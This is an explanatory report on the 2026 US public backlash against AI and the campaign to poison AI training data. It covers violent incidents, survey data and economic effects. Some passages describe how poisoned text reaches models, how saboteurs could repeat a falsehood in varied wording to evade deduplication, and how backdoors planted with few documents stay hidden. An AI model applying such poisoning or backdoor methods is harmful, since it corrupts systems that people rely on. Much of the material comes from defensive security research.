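# The public backlash against AI in April 2026 and the movement to poison its training data

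## What happened in April 2026, and how AI models depend on web data

The backlash against AI is public hostility, strongest in the United States, towards AI companies and their data centres, the buildings full of computers where they train and run AI. People have expressed it through unfavourable poll answers, local campaigns against construction and, in two cases in April 2026, violence. Alongside it, a smaller movement has tried to damage the technology itself. Its members put corrupted text and code on the web, hoping that AI companies will collect it and use it to train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text and code from very large collections of both, known as training data.

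Seven events in April 2026 drew wider attention to the hostility and the sabotage. At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home and 'No Data Centers' note* (2026). Police allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Court documents cited in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) describe the man as an opponent of AI who feared human extinction. On 13 April, Stanford University released the AI Index, its annual statistical report on the field. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026)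 notes that Americans were warier of AI than people elsewhere.

Two days later three academics at Monash University in Australia asked in The Conversation, a site where scholars write for general readers, whether sabotaging training data could count as civil disobedience. Stuff also published the essay, as *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026). On 20 April speckx's *AI Resistance* (2026) started a long thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, about a blog post whose writer took hope from the number of people who loathe AI. In the second half of the month The New Republic also published *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, which discussed the two attacks alongside the Stanford figures. On 27 April the New York Times published Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*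 (2026), which the Miami Herald later reprinted. It describes pastors, farmers and musicians who had never been politically active before taking up the issue.

Nothing in the reporting suggests that a common organisation was behind all this. Indianapolis police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident, and its apparent motive was a local building project rather than fear of human extinction. The opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from 2024 to 2026, so it reflects opinion formed before the attacks, not a reaction to them. The critics do share a grievance about who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it. The New Republic quoted the journalist Jasmine Sun, who defines the new populism as treating AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". Despite their differences, the people the Times interviewed worry that technology companies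 care more about profit than about how AI affects ordinary lives.

Most of the critics in the text that the Miami Herald reprinted ask for regulation, or at least for a debate before AI becomes entrenched, and a few belong to a group that wants to halt its development. The saboteurs want existing models to work worse. Their best-known project, Poison Fountain, began around the turn of the year, well before the April headlines. Futurism described its purpose as tricking AI companies' data-collecting programs into taking in material that sabotages the models. Unlike a campaign for regulation, Poison Fountain doesn't depend on persuading voters and officials, but its text has to survive every stage between a web page and a finished model.

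### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

One false page illustrates those stages. A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website that ranked "the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", with the journalist in first place, based on a championship that does not exist. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reproduces the journalist's account. Following the page through the whole process shows how the claim reached the chatbots and how it could not have.

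**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that visits web pages and stores copies of them. It starts from a list of addresses, downloads each page, and adds the links it finds to the list, so it can find the hot-dog article after downloading a page that links to it. AI companies run their own crawlers, and many developers also build training datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Site owners can resist by listing unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, though crawlers may ignore it. They can also limit how many pages one visitor can request, or use legal agreements.

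This is the stage most open to a saboteur, since anyone can publish. The journalist had a website, but someone without one could comment on another person's page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them, or about 6,200 pages. It also examined automatically placed advertisements and concluded that they are not a practical way to poison the data. The Monash academics mention simpler methods, such as joking on Reddit or editing Wikipedia. Code can reach training data by a separate route. StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, relies on files from public code repositories, so serving Poison Fountain's code from a website would not be enough. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) therefore had to consider what would happen if somebody uploaded that code to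 such a repository.

Much of a raw crawl is useless for training because it consists of menus, advertisements, spam and duplicate text. Developers therefore curate the data with software that extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, discards pages that are too short or repetitive, and removes duplicates. Often a smaller model then scores the remaining pages for quality. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the pages that are left. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* shows that only some kinds of poison survive this rewriting.

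The hot-dog article would probably pass ordinary filters, which mostly judge the form of a text and do not check its facts. It is fluent English and exists in only one copy. A page of random words would be much less likely to pass. A saboteur has no access to the filters and can only write something likely to get through. One participant in the speckx thread argued that a public poisoning tool helps companies defend against it, because they can run the tool and train a detector on its output. Another replied that email spam filtering stays good only while companies care to pay for it. The detector argument is strong for a tool whose output has a recognisable style, but weaker for a false statement in ordinary prose, which may have no distinguishing feature to detect.

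**Pretraining.** The text that remains goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software first cuts it into tokens, the units that models process, which average about four characters in English. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error there is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that does come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program averages these errors over a batch of text, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to the next batch. A large model goes through trillions of tokens this way.

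That arithmetic is the same whether a sentence is true or false. When the program processes the hot-dog article, it adjusts the parameters to make the journalist's name slightly more probable after words about reporters and hot dogs. Processing one page once usually has only a small effect. Repetition strengthens it, so a saboteur would do better to put the same falsehood on many pages, worded differently on each so that they are not removed as duplicates.

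Outsiders can rarely check whether poisoning has worked on a commercial model. Lynch reports that the largest companies increasingly keep their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts secret. Neither saboteurs nor researchers can look up whether a poisoned page entered a company's training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* therefore traces poisoned pages into Common Crawl and a publicly released training collection, where anyone can search for them.

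**Post-training.** After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much use for answering questions. Developers train it further on selected examples of good answers, ratings from people or software, and tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems and programming exercises. Developers and their contractors choose most of this material, so outsiders who publish on the web have little direct influence on it.

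This stage can still undo a saboteur's earlier damage. If a model has learned to write faulty code, thousands of programming exercises that reward only working code will counteract the habit. But nobody is likely to write an exercise that corrects the hot-dog ranking. At most, ratings might train the model to express doubt about obscure claims in general.

**Retrieval.** Google's Gemini app, among others, was repeating the hot-dog ranking less than 24 hours after the article was published. Pretraining and post-training a large model take weeks or months, too long for the article to have reached the models that way, and the parameters then stay fixed until the developers train the model again. The speed points instead to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages when a user asks a question, although Schneier's title describes the case as one of training data. The system sends a query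 to a search engine, fetches the text of a few pages and places it next to the question, and the model composes an answer from both.

Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. Targeting it is by far the quickest way for a saboteur to alter an answer, and it takes only one page. But the page affects only questions that bring it up in a search, and it works best when few other pages cover the same topic, which is surely one reason a ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters worked so well. The effect ends once the owner deletes the page and the search engine drops its copy, whereas a falsehood that enters the parameters remains after the page it came from is gone.

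### What poisoners may be trying to do

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful material where a model will learn from it. So far as the hot-dog article worked through retrieval rather than training, it was a related but separate kind of attack, though journalists often call both poisoning. Criminals may poison data, and so may artists who want to spoil their pictures for any company that copies them without permission. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning*, describes the artists' use as a defence. Whether an attempt can succeed depends less on the poisoner's motive than on the change they want to make in the model.

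Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. The Monash academics describe the same aim when they define data poisoning as inserting "misleading, biased, or nonsensical content" to make a model's outputs worse. This goal is ambitious because a model learns its general skills from an enormous number of sound examples. Faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the training data, and any harm it does in pretraining has to survive post-training. A poisoner therefore needs a large volume of bad data, or some reason to think the damage will spread well beyond the subject of the poisoned pages.

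Planting one specific falsehood requires less, because the false pages compete only with other pages on the same subject. In the speckx thread, commenters jokingly insisted that Fortnite, one of the most popular video games in the world, does not exist. They have no realistic chance of instilling that claim in a model, given the mass of pages about the game. Another commenter recalled that users of the site had invented a game called "Qwitzatteracht" a few years earlier and written about it to fool future models. No true pages competed with theirs, but when the commenter asked ChatGPT about the game in April 2026, the chatbot treated the word as a misspelling of a phrase from the novel *Dune*. A lack of competition evidently does not guarantee success, though this is a single anecdote and the comments may never have entered the training data.

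A falsehood that does take hold in a model can be hard to notice. Mirjalili cites PoisonGPT, a model that researchers compromised to show that it could spread false information while seeming entirely normal. They edited a finished model's parameters directly, so the case is evidence of how well such damage can be hidden, but it is little evidence of how easily a web page could cause it. In the Hacker News thread, one participant thought obscure subjects were the best targets because a company has no commercial reason to correct errors about, say, the fastest ways to complete a particular video game. Another replied that poisoning nobody cares about does not matter. The first answered that it might matter to a small community that wanted to keep its knowledge from people who only ask chatbots.

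The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a phrase that makes the model produce nonsense or, more dangerously, reveal private data. Because the model otherwise behaves as usual, ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. The trigger need not appear in the poisoned material. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. They planted this backdoor through fine-tuning, a form of post-training that uses a small set of chosen examples. People who only publish web pages seldom have access to this stage of training.

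Backdoors can also enter through pretraining, and may need little material. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests run with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As few as 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor in every model, and the number needed did not rise with the size of the model or its training data. A likely reason is that the trigger phrase is rare, so hardly any clean pages use it in a way that would counteract the poisoned documents.

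This result has become the most quoted fact about data poisoning, and people often overstate it. The Monash academics write that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of "AI models of any size", but the tests only included models up to 13 billion parameters. They also concerned a backdoor, which changes the model's answers only when someone supplies the trigger. The result doesn't show how much faulty code it would take to make a model worse at programming for everybody.

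## What surveys show about attitudes to AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the research site Our World in Data and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in all five. Many Americans have mixed or neutral feelings about AI, and only a minority dislike it strongly, so The New Republic's April headline that the public hates the AI industry goes further than the surveys support. In most other countries surveyed, more people view AI favourably than unfavourably.

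### The polls behind the April headlines

The claim that AI is less popular than ICE, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, comes from a poll for NBC News (2026). Two polling firms interviewed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. The voters rated their feelings towards 14 names, mostly of politicians, parties and institutions, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. The net score is the percentage of positive ratings minus the percentage of negative ones.

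| Rated by voters (%) | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Very negative (part of negative) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26 | 27 | 46 | 22 | −20 |
| ICE | 38 | 6 | 56 | 47 | −18 |
| Donald Trump | 41 | 6 | 53 | 47 | −12 |

The two-point difference between the net scores of AI and ICE is within the poll's margin of error, which is 3.1 points for a single percentage and larger for a difference between two net scores. More voters dislike ICE than AI, and far more dislike it strongly. AI's net score is lower because fewer voters like it. Of the 14 names in the poll, only the television host Stephen Colbert and Pope Leo XIV drew a smaller share of "very negative" ratings than AI.

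Gizmodo's headline, *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*, therefore gets the comparison backwards if hatred means strong dislike. The New Republic called the AI industry less popular than ICE or Trump, but the pollsters had asked about "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", not about the companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent*, reported the 26% and 46% figures as well as the ranking.

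The New York Times' figure of 55% comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults, chosen by random dialling, from 19 to 23 March and asked whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in "your day-to-day life". Harm was the answer of 55%, and good the answer of 34%. The reporter's text, as reprinted by the Miami Herald, said these people saw AI "as a force for harm rather than good" and didn't mention daily life. The omission matters because opinion varied with the subject. On education, 64% expected more harm than good, but on health care the public split almost evenly, 45% to 43%.

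Gallup surveyed 1,572 members of Generation Z between 24 February and 4 March, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The share who agreed that AI makes them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year, as Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reported, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. Hope fell from 27% to 18%. Curiosity was still the most common response, Gizmodo noted, and anxiety held steady. Walsh (2026), in *Frustration, Skepticism*, quoted Gallup's description of a generation "neither wholly rejecting AI nor fully embracing it".

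Stanford HAI's AI Index, published in April, compared expert and public opinion using Pew Research Center data that was more than a year old. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts living in the United States between August and October of that year. It counted as experts people who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work related to AI, so many of them had a professional stake in the technology. 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%.

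The New Republic shortened the question about how people do their jobs to "on jobs", which makes the experts sound more optimistic about employment than they were. Of the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs and 19% expected more, compared with 64% and 5% of the public. Similar shares of experts (11%) and the public (9%) expected AI to have a positive effect on elections.

Many people who don't expect AI to have a positive effect on society are ambivalent or unsure rather than hostile. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Only 16% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be positive, and 40% expected it to be negative. The other 44% or so expected it to be equally good and bad or were not sure. Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* cited a similar figure, fewer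 than 20% expecting a positive impact, to support the claim that "everyone basically hates it". That claim counts everyone who is ambivalent or undecided as hostile.

### How a middle answer changes the result

Whether a majority of Americans say they expect harm from AI depends on whether pollsters offer a middle answer. Quinnipiac's question gave people two choices; Quinnipiac University (2026) prints it in full with its earlier results. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In the latest edition, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% chose that answer, 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good.

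Quinnipiac found that most Americans expect more harm than good from AI, while Gallup, which offered a middle answer, found that most see a balance. The middle answer drew more heavily on optimists than on pessimists. The share choosing harm was 16 points lower in Gallup's survey than in Quinnipiac's, while the share choosing good was 25 points lower. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by about 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's poll and by more than 4 to 1 in Gallup's. Offering a middle answer therefore removes the majority who expect more harm, but it also makes AI's supporters look very scarce.

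The months between the two polls probably do not explain the difference, because a similar gap appeared a year earlier. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) reported that 44% expected more harm. The next month, Gallup asked 3,007 adults its own question, with the same middle answer, and 31% chose more harm (Gallup, 2025). Some of the gap may come from other differences between the polls. Quinnipiac asked by telephone about the future and people's own daily lives, while Gallup asked in a web survey about AI's effects in general.

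Other pollsters who offer a middle answer also find that only about one American in ten calls AI good on balance. Roser notes that in Pew's latest survey 37% chose the middle answer and 9% chose the positive one, the same share as in Gallup's. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, 35% called it negative and 10% called it positive.

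### Whether the hostility is growing

The New Republic described a "rapidly growing populist backlash", but Pew's polls show rapid growth in concern only if measured from before 2023. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed almost level, at 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. The share who were more excited halved from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

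In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University first asked its version of the question in April 2025, when Gallup's figure was unusually low. In less than a year, the share expecting more harm rose 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell 4 points and the share with no opinion fell 7. More of the new pessimism seems to have come from people who had been undecided than from people who had liked AI, although separate samples can't show which individuals changed their answers.

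Negative views of AI have grown most clearly among young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share of this age group with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. Together with the Generation Z survey, these figures are good evidence of a recent change that does not show in Pew's nearly flat national average.

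Attitudes to AI changed little in the polls that followed the events of April. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. In February, before the attacks, a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues had found 63% answering "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", so the two polls are not perfectly comparable, but the main figure hardly differs. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a September poll for The Economist, describes increasing worry alongside high expectations.

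Many people in both parties are concerned about AI, but Democrats are more concerned than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

### Attitudes beside use

Americans have used AI more in recent years even as their opinion of it has worsened. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys. About a quarter used them daily. Thirty percent of all adults, or about three in five chatbot users, thought the tools helped their productivity, and 5% thought they hurt it.

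This is less contradictory than it looks, because people judge their own prospects separately from society's. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. The difference is greater for work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing reports and still expect AI to reduce the number of people employed to write them.

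Some of the hostility comes from people who have used AI. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet Pew found the most pessimism among those under 30, 48% of whom expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Among people who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The knowledgeable group was also more excited, so familiarity seems to go with stronger opinions both for and against AI.

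The fact that people use AI is weak evidence that they approve of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of respondents had used AI to research a topic, but 76% thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever.

### How high voters rank AI

A voter can dislike AI and still care much more about grocery prices. In the March poll for NBC News, pollsters asked voters to choose the country's most important issue from a list of nine that didn't include AI. Inflation and the cost of living tied with threats to democracy at 26%, followed by immigration and border security at 13% and jobs and the economy at 11%. Only 1% of voters volunteered an issue that wasn't on the list.

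That result can't show where AI would have ranked, because people seldom name an issue that the interviewer hasn't mentioned. Voters worried about automation may have chosen jobs, and those worried about electricity for data centres may have chosen the cost of living. But the result doesn't support the idea that AI itself was a leading national concern in the spring. In later AP-NORC figures, about eight in ten adults said that protecting workers and keeping AI under human control should be important aims of the government's approach to AI. They were ranking goals within AI policy, not weighing AI against health care or inflation.

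Support for regulation is broad, but the level depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% thought it had done too little. When a survey cited by Stanford HAI asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough, 41% chose "not far enough", 27% chose "too far", and more than a third were unsure.

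Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the NBC poll, 20% of voters preferred the Republicans on the issue, 19% preferred the Democrats, and 33% thought neither would do a good job. Labow reports that by September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Opinion is firmer when people are asked about a data centre near them. Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults would oppose an AI data centre in their own community and 24% would support one. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. People often object to large industrial projects for the same reasons, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day could hold all of these objections. Opposing a data centre also gives local campaigners a specific decision to fight, which a general worry about AI does not.

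### Opinion outside the United States

Hostility to AI varies by region. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), published in September, reports on a Gallup survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Worry was highest in Western countries. Similarly, an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in March and April 2025, which Stanford HAI reproduces, found that people in North America and Europe were generally less excited and more nervous about AI than people elsewhere.

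*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a result Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Stanford HAI cites an online survey of 47 countries that found a different pattern among employees. More than 80% of those in India, China and Nigeria used AI regularly, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Online samples in poorer countries contain too many young, urban and educated people, so the survey probably exaggerates use there. Its figures are still a reason to doubt that heavy use alone makes a population hostile to AI.

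Trust in government varies across countries in much the same way as feelings about AI. In the data Stanford HAI used, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. People who expect effective rules may find AI less threatening, although a comparison between countries can't show that this explains the pattern.

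Optimism and anxiety can also rise together. Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year, while the share who said these products made them nervous reached 52%. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points, while excitement there rose by 2.

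## Competing explanations of the hostility to AI companies

In April, The New Republic blamed the AI industry for its own unpopularity. It argued that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic have for years alternated between predicting that AI will exterminate humanity with a biological weapon and predicting that it will take people's jobs and leave them with gig work. Such talk may impress investors, but most people are worrying about a shaky job market and the price of food, housing and petrol. They also see data centres pushing up local electricity bills. They might accept these problems in return for a clear public benefit, but the magazine found little sign of one. In its account, distrust grows because nobody outside the companies can hold them to their promises to do better, and because some lobby against the kind of policy they claim to favour.

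Executives did make such forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies need to do a much better*). The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, suspects that the companies wanted to impress Wall Street and frighten businesses into adopting AI quickly, and realised too late that they were frightening everyone else. Altman and Amodei have since softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepare to go public, according to Ma (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*.

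The New Republic based its description of the public mood on the journalist Jasmine Sun's idea of AI populism. *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun's essay for the newsletter jasmi.news, defines it as a worldview that treats AI as more than a normal technology. AI populists see AI as an elite political project, "manufactured by out-of-touch billionaires and pushed onto an unwilling public" to lay off workers and watch the population. Sun added that they don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless cars are somewhat safer. The New Republic left out this point, which fits badly with the magazine's own argument. If usefulness hardly matters to AI populists, a clear public benefit would not persuade them to accept higher bills.

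Sun attributes the anger more to income and power, drawing on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people accept technologies that let them do new things, such as the telescope, and resist those that replace their labour, such as the power loom. Sun also argues that most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what it builds, so they use whatever influence they have, including over a local decision about a data centre. The investor Mark Cuban made a similar point in June, writing that the fight against data centres "has nothing to do with data centers" (quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Everyone agrees that you hate AI*).

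Sun's term may make the public's views sound more developed than they are. In *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, the blogger precariatmusings doubts that most people are forming a new worldview about AI. They may simply resent the people in charge, with AI as the latest target of an older anger.

### What businesses have gained from AI

As evidence that AI's benefits are doubtful, The New Republic wrote that 80% of companies actively using AI had reported no effect on productivity. The figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In their original February summary, Yotzov and colleagues gave the share reporting no effect as "over 80% of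 firms", apparently including firms that did not use AI.

The magazine's version is nevertheless about right. In the March revision of the paper, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee, and 69% of firms used AI. If all the non-users are among the 89%, then 58 of every 69 users, or 84%, saw no effect.

The survey in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) measures executives' impressions of the previous three years, when many firms were only starting to use AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They estimated that it had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% so far, and expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

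The New Republic's other figure, that 95% of corporate AI pilot programmes had no return, rests on much weaker evidence. It comes from a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report's finding that 5% of pilots were extracting millions in value, while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". A pilot without a measurable impact can still have a return, since a tool that saves each employee an hour a week may never show up in the accounts.

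BigDATAwire noted that the MIT researchers offered little explanation of how they had calculated the 95%. The researchers counted a pilot as a failure unless it produced a sustained rise in profit, even if it brought some other benefit. They also reported that about 67% of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33% of internal ones, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that only 5% of custom business tools reach production. Critics also questioned the project's ties to companies developing AI agents. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes the scholar Kevin Werbach, who called on the project to release its full data or retract the report. The NBER survey supports much the same point without these problems, and The New Republic would have done better to rely on it alone.

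Evidence from later in 2026 shows gains in particular kinds of work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million recorded work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. When programmers used AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, colleagues spent more time checking the code and sent more of it back for revision. A programmer can therefore be right that AI speeds up the work while an executive at the same firm sees no change in sales. An engineer cited in The New Republic had warned that companies inflate their internal productivity figures to meet adoption targets. That objection applies less to Chen and Stratton's findings, because they analysed the activity records themselves.

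Small businesses may gain more. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, found that small sellers on a Chinese shopping platform raised their monthly sales by 51.6% after adopting its built-in AI tools. Estimates for ordinary companies are very uncertain. American financial executives surveyed by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks credited AI with an average productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025 alone (*AI Survey Appendix*). That is about six times the NBER survey's figure for three years, though the samples and questions differed.

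AI's effect on the American economy as a whole still looks small. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a review completed mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve concluded that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

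Business productivity is an odd measure of whether the public benefits from AI. A company that raises output per worker by hiring fewer people counts as a success in these studies, but the reduced hiring could make AI less popular.

### Jobs for young workers

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from workers at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for changes at individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. By mid-2026, the number of young workers in highly exposed jobs was shrinking by 3.8% a year, compared with 0.2% for workers of all ages in exposed jobs, according to newer payroll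 data described in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for the same damage in unemployment and did not find it. It used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the study counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both findings can be true if young people who can't get work in exposed occupations find it elsewhere.

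In France, the main change appears to have been in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. They also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. The executives in the NBER survey also expected about two-thirds of their job cuts over the next three years to come from reduced hiring.

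None of this resembles the mass unemployment that executives forecast, but it gives young adults, whose opinion of AI has worsened most, a better reason for pessimism than older adults have. Still, workers do not simply accept executives' forecasts. When the NBER researchers asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions, the employees expected AI to increase employment at their own firms by about 0.5%, while American executives expected a 1.2% cut.

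### Electricity bills in Virginia

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and The New Republic wrote that household electricity rates there could rise by up to 25% by 2030. The figure appears to come from a 2025 computer model of the American power system, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and North Carolina State University. The model projected that growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining would raise the cost of generating electricity by 8% nationally and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia. Carnegie Mellon's own headline presented the increase in generating costs as an increase in bills, as did news reports such as Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025).

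A household's bill also covers wires, maintenance and other costs. If generation made up half of a bill, a 25% rise in its cost would add 12.5% to the total. The projection covers only part of Virginia and doesn't show how regulators would divide the cost between households and data centres.

The researchers have since raised their estimates. The version published in May, described in NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026), puts the increases at 6% to 29% nationally and up to 57% in some regions. Virginia is again among the places with the steepest increases, though spreading new data centres around the country would reduce them. These are increases in wholesale prices, so they are still not a forecast of household bills.

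Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres were paying the full cost of the service they received, but that growing demand for power was likely to increase other customers' costs, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. The New Republic was right that data centres threaten to make electricity more expensive, but wrong to present 25% as a projection of what Virginian households will pay.

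### Distrust that is older than ChatGPT

In August, Amodei denied that warnings about AI had turned the public against it. The investor Gavin Baker had accused him of this on a podcast, and complained that the resulting hostility was feeding opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei answered on X that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people have no faith in business, government or technology firms and expect all of them to find "some new way to screw them over" (Willison, 2026). He thought the causes went back decades. He argued that "actually curing cancer" would help but advertising would not, because most people now regard the promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive.

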